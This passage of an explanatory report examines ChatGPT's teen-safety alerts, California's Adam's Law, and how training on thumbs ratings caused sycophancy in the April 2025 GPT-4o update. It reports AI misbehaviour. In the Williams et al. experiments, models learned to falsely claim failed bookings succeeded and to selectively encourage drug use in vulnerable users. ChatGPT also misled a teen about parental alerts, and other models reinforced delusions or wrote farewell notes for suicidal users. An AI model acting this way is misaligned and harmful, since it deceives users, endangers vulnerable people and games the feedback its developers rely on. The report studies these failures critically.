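Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for longer. This is evidence that the alerts are unreliable, but its strength depends on how many such accounts there were, which Common Sense Media did not report. If there were five, a system that sent an alert 45% of the time would still have sent none in about one test out of 20. If there were 13, the same would be true of a system that sent an alert about 20% of the time. In either case, the result makes a reliable system very unlikely, but it doesn't show that alerts never work on new accounts.

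OpenAI's objection also weakens the conclusion about history. The accounts that produced alerts had presumably been linked for weeks, so the three-hour delay could explain at least part of the difference between old and new accounts. A better test would link all the accounts a few days in advance, give half of them several weeks of homework questions and the other half several weeks of troubled conversations, and then make the same disclosure on each.

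Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, the delay matters to families. A parent may link the accounts because something frightened them that evening, and they could be most worried about the first three hours.

### What the assistant did in the meantime

Common Sense Media also tested the automatic replies by running the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch. Its psychiatrists thought 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The share of replies to those 201 that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. It fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on depression. The share that offered any resource, including a doctor or a general medical service, fell only from 77% to 74%, and more replies encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult (94%, up from 87%). OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen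 settings aren't necessarily the cause.

ChatGPT also offered a resource in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought needed none. If we treat the offer of a resource as a flag, its sensitivity was 74% and its false-positive rate on this topic was 90%. Some of the 27 may have been sensible suggestions to see a doctor. But a teenager who keeps getting emergency advice about ordinary problems may no longer read it when they need it.

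Some parts of the product also seemed not to respond to what other parts had detected. Testers using accounts registered to adults said they were 13 and wrote about 1,000 prompts over a week. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version. The app asked one tester for an App Store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. It asked another tester, who was playing a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, which of two replies they preferred. Letting a crisis flag switch off such requests would spare users, and developers would lose nothing of value, because a preference expressed in that state is weak evidence of a reply's quality.

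### The price of linking sessions

Pooling flags requires the developer to keep some record of each user across conversations. Without one, users can bypass a safeguard unintentionally. ChatGPT's break reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, and testers who sent nearly 400 prompts in three hours saw none because they had spread the prompts over several chats.

For the rule described above, it would be enough for the developer to keep a count of flags that expires after a month, rather than the conversations themselves. OpenAI's short-lived safety summaries are a compromise of this kind. A bare count reveals less if it leaks, but a reviewer who sees "three flags" can't tell a novelist from someone in danger without opening the chats. The developer therefore has to read more of users' conversations to lower the risk of acting on a mistake.

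Reading conversations can expose users' personal details. OpenAI told Cox that its filter misses some of these details, particularly in short conversations. Removing names would not work for a safety referral, because the police need to know whom to visit.

A notice can also reach the wrong person. The 14-year-old in Common Sense Media's test lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A system that alerts linked parents would notify him if he had linked his account. Letting users choose the contact, as OpenAI does for adults, avoids this, but a teenager in trouble might name a friend of the same age, or nobody. A person who reads the conversation before the notice is sent could catch such a case, which is probably the best argument for keeping human reviewers despite the delay.

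Finally, people may confide in an assistant because they think nobody else will know. If users learn that certain words can trigger a call to their parents, some will stop using those words, and the classifier will miss more of the people it is meant to find. This is a reason to keep the more drastic responses rare and to be honest about alerts rather than hide them. In one test, ChatGPT told a teenager that it wouldn't contact their parents even though parental notifications were on. A teenager who discovers that this was untrue is unlikely to confide in ChatGPT again.

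### What the law requires

California has gone furthest in making some of these choices legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The law takes effect in July 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), and OpenAI supported it. It replaces the duties towards known minors in SB 243, the state's earlier companion chatbot law.

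According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, California requires operators that admit children to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to have a written crisis protocol that includes referrals to crisis services. The protocol must also provide for certain actions when there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, and in some cases the operator must notify a parent. OpenAI used almost the same words for its referral threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case, so the protocol's effect will depend heavily on how strictly operators interpret them.

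By default, operators must also limit children to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Turning off memory protects privacy and may make the chatbot less like a friend. It doesn't by itself stop the developer from counting flags on the account, but a developer that relied on this memory to recognise a worsening crisis would need another method.

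Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that both the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, depend mainly on companies' own tests and disclosures. The company decides what counts as harmful behaviour, chooses the method and publishes the result, and no third party has to confirm it.

### The case for outside audit

Adam's Law is also the first in the United States to require independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The dispute over Common Sense Media's test shows why access to company records matters. When no alert arrives, an outsider can't tell whether the classifier missed the danger, a reviewer dismissed the flag, the conversation was still in a queue or the message failed to send. Each would need a different remedy. An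 auditor with OpenAI's records could quickly find out which of these happened, and could also check when each pair of accounts became linked.

Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, points out that chatbots are harder to study from outside than social media. Researchers can collect public posts, but only the user and the company see a chat. A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it at any time. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021, and Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023.

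He compares chatbots to food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples. The comparison is a better argument for inspection than for a legal definition of a safe conversation. A laboratory can measure bacteria in a sample of chicken, but clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time. Auditors could start with what is easier to measure, such as how many flags staff read, how long a flag waits, how many of the auditor's planted test cases lead to the promised action, and how often the developer acts on a false alarm.

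They would still need to see some real conversations, because invented crises tend to be clearer than real ones. Access to real conversations is disputed even when the user has died. Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie Rottenberg discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT while hiding much of her distress from her family and her therapist, and died in February 2025. Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers the chats of users who have died, but Altman has refused to do this without the users' consent, according to Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Both positions have merit, and a developer could partly satisfy each by asking users in advance whether researchers may read their chats after they die, as countries do with organ donation. The people who agreed might differ from those who refused, but researchers would have conversations that nobody had selected for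 a lawsuit or a news story.

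## When ratings decide how the assistant is trained and released

Developers who monitor an assistant through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may fail to notice flattery, and they may cause it if they also use those ratings to train the assistant or choose which version to release.

Training usually combines several scores, called rewards. Suppose a developer's main reward covers qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the developer adds a second that predicts whether the user would press thumbs up. Owen asks whether he may stop paying rent, and the model writes two possible replies. The scores in this example are invented.

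| Reply | Main reward | Predicted thumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Candid: no, you could lose your home | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agreeable: yes, you are within your rights | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If predicted thumbs carry a share *w* of the weight and the main reward carries the rest, the totals are:

candid = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

agreeable = 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two replies score equally when *w* is one-third. At a weight of 30%, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69, and at 40% the agreeable one does, at 0.72 to 0.68. This small increase in weight would start pushing the model towards telling Owen what he wants to hear, although nobody at the company had decided that it should. In other exchanges the scores would cross at other weights, so the assistant's overall behaviour would probably change more gradually.

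The change would also look like progress, because the predicted share of thumbs up would rise from 50% to 90% as agreeable replies replaced candid ones, even though the main reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Once a developer trains on these ratings, a higher share of thumbs up is weak evidence that the assistant has improved.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings and changed memory and how the model used fresh information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

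With the invented scores, this can happen even if no one raises the weight on thumbs. The candid reply wins when the main reward has 70% of the weight and thumbs have 30%. If the developer then adds a third reward on which both replies score the same, and takes its 20% from the main reward, the main reward drops to 50%. The agreeable reply then wins because thumbs carry more than half as much weight as the main reward.

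OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the model.

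The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

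OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good.

### What the user test could show

The user test was an A/B test, in which a developer randomly gives some users a new version and compares them with users who have the old one. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but OpenAI compared them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between paired replies, and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings had also helped train the new version, so part of the favourable result may only have confirmed that the training worked.

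Return visits also seem to have counted in favour of the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four said that users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave the reporters the company's usual defence that return rates are a sign of usefulness, but this doesn't establish how much those rates influenced the choice of HH.

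An A/B test is also much better at detecting small changes in approval than at detecting rare harm. Suppose each version gets 50,000 users who each leave one rating, and positivity rises from 80% to 81%. That difference is about four times its standard error, so the developer can be confident that it is real. Suppose the new version also doubles the rate of serious harm, from one in 10,000 users to two. In the test, the old version would harm about five users and the new one about ten. Even if the developer identified them all, the new version would look no worse in about one test in eight. If 500 million people then used it, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week at the time, it would harm 50,000 more of them than the old version would.

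The test also compares a version only with its predecessor, so it won't reveal a problem that both share. HH replaced GG, a version from late March, and OpenAI went back to GG when it withdrew HH. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic.

By then OpenAI had already received a warning. In March, Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. No satisfaction measure would have picked up this kind of warning, because these users were delighted with ChatGPT.

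The two accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the testers had named the problem, OpenAI overruled a specific warning that it could have checked in a few days, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague feeling.

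One correct warning doesn't show that testers' instincts are reliable. HH was one of several major updates to GPT-4o, and if the testers had complained about all of them, a complaint about HH would have carried little information. A developer could measure how reliable testers are by recording every objection before launch and later checking which ones were right. Until the developer has such a record, it makes sense to treat an objection as a reason to delay and test, rather than as proof that the update is bad.

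### Training on simulated users

A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in experiments how training on user feedback could go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, then repeated the process with more simulated users.

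Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but users couldn't see the failure. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them because they approved when it did.

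The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged their plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Nothing in the training discouraged this, because the model gained approval from the 2% and lost none from the other 98%.

A developer who looked at averages would hardly notice the change. If the harmful replies raised approval among the 2% from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 points. In this case, Williams and colleagues found no difference from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

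Their remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even as up to three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harm only a little but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about tickets and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

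These experiments show what behavior training can produce if such users exist, but not how many real people resemble them. The simulated users followed the researchers' instructions, and some settings were deliberately extreme. The models were also small by current standards. Llama had 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although the same problems appeared in a model with 27 billion.

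Cheng and colleagues have since filled part of this gap by studying real people, who preferred agreeable replies. According to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026), their paper warns of "perverse incentives" because the feature that causes harm also drives engagement. However, they didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, so they didn't test whether it would learn to exploit them. Training on human judgements doesn't have to end as it did in the simulations. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested was designed to reward more than approval, and it didn't substantially favour distorting replies. The outcome probably depends a great deal on what else the developer rewards.

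### Rewarding satisfaction later

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company said it would change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction, and the longer list of changes it published a few days later doesn't include this one.

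Suppose the developer in the rent example replaces the prediction of the user's immediate thumbs rating with a prediction of how the user will rate the reply three months later. The main rewards are still 0.8 and 0.6. Whether the change helps depends on what happens to users in those three months.

| What happens in three months | Candid reply | Agreeable reply | Weight on later ratings at which the agreeable reply wins |
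|---|---|---|---|
| The user stays content, harmed or not | 0.5 | 0.9 | Above 33% |
| Flattery loses its novelty | 0.5 | 0.6 | Above 67% |
| The user finds out that the agreeable advice was wrong | 0.7 | 0.2 | Never |
| The user comes to expect agreement | 0.3 | 0.9 | Above 25% |

Later ratings correct well for novelty, which inflated the early lead of warm assistants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. They would also work in Owen's case, but only if the developer waited until after his eviction notice, which came after two months. His rating after one month would still be enthusiastic.

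They do nothing for someone who is harmed but stays content, such as a user who still believes he has made a great discovery. In the last row, waiting makes matters worse. If months of agreement have made the user less tolerant of criticism, the developer will reward the assistant for changing what the user wants. Williams and colleagues note that some researchers expect manipulation to become a greater problem when developers train over longer periods, because the model has more time to influence the person who rates it. Their own training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show a significant increase in harm.

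Later ratings also make poor training data because a user may receive hundreds of replies in three months, and one rating at the end hardly shows which of them helped. Users like Nadia may never give a rating, and a developer who used return visits instead would reward the assistant for evenings like Karl's.

Later ratings would be more useful as a check on a release. A long-term panel of users, with some kept on the old version, could supply them as long as the developer never trained on the answers. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the results for one update would often have arrived after the next.

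### What ratings are still good for

Users' judgments are often right. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer who ignored these ratings would miss code that doesn't run and refusals that make no sense. Users also helped expose problems with the GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people complained as soon as it came out, and one showed ChatGPT describing a "soggy cereal cafe" as having potential.

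Respect for users' judgement is a good reason to let them choose how an assistant talks. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less, some said the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Wanting a warm assistant isn't a mistake, and OpenAI now lets people choose among several personalities. But liking warmth doesn't mean wanting bad legal advice, and a thumbs up doesn't show whether someone is rating the tone or the advice. Owen could reasonably choose a friendly assistant and still want it to tell him when he is about to lose his home.

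This suggests using ratings differently for different questions. Users' approval is fairly good training data when they can check the result, as with a spreadsheet formula, but not when they ask whether they are right in a quarrel. The developer can use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations to read, but shouldn't automatically train against the replies that receive them, since Owen would quite likely have given one to the candid reply.

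Commercial pressure makes such restraint difficult. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Sycophancy since the update

Just after the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix. Later tests suggest that some developers have reduced it considerably, though they don't show how much of the improvement came from using ratings differently.

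OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to a Digital Trends article that draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The company also says that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Even small failure rates add up in long conversations. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, about 39% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, which would lower that share.

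In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) at the City University of New York and King's College London independently tested five models on long conversations. In a 116-turn conversation, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. They gave the models all of this conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a new message such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning the delusion.

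| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher for safety when given more of the conversation, so long conversations don't necessarily weaken a model's safeguards.

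The study used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so it doesn't measure the damage from the April 2025 update. It also relied on one invented user and, in nearly every case, a single reply from each model to each message. The gap between the best and worst models is still large enough to be convincing, but the exact scores aren't reliable.

A developer who tests only for flattery could pass a model that calmly confirms a false belief. GPT-4o scored only 1.00 for praising the user but 2.13 for accepting his delusions. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with people. Making an agreeable reply more neutral in tone didn't change its effect, WTOP News reports.

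Lee's conversation came from the second. The researcher held it in ChatGPT in September 2025 with GPT-5.0 Instant, a model from the generation that OpenAI described as much less sycophantic. By the end, the model had taken the name "Anima", claimed an emerging consciousness and was helping Lee to log evidence for the simulation. Because the researcher was steering towards this result, the conversation is weak evidence of how often it happens, but it evidently could still happen despite an average reduction of two-thirds.

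Results also depend on whether researchers test a model through the chat interface that ordinary users see or through the API, the direct connection for programmers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports very different results from the two in a set of 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, though it still misbehaved substantially. Nicholls and colleagues tested their five models only through an API, so their ranking may not hold exactly for the finished products.

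*DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on real episodes of psychological harm, found that newer and larger models weren't consistently better. Failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the models were given 350 more messages of earlier conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement in 11 models, including GPT-5. When a forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases on average, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

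The largest independent test is by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

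Older models were more likely to give harmful help without a warning. Newer models increasingly give both, for example by urging a user to seek support and then writing the farewell note the user asked for. That reply may satisfy the user, and it may also get a high score from a grader that checks only for a hotline number. If a developer trained the model on that grader's scores, the model could learn to add a hotline number to every farewell note it writes.
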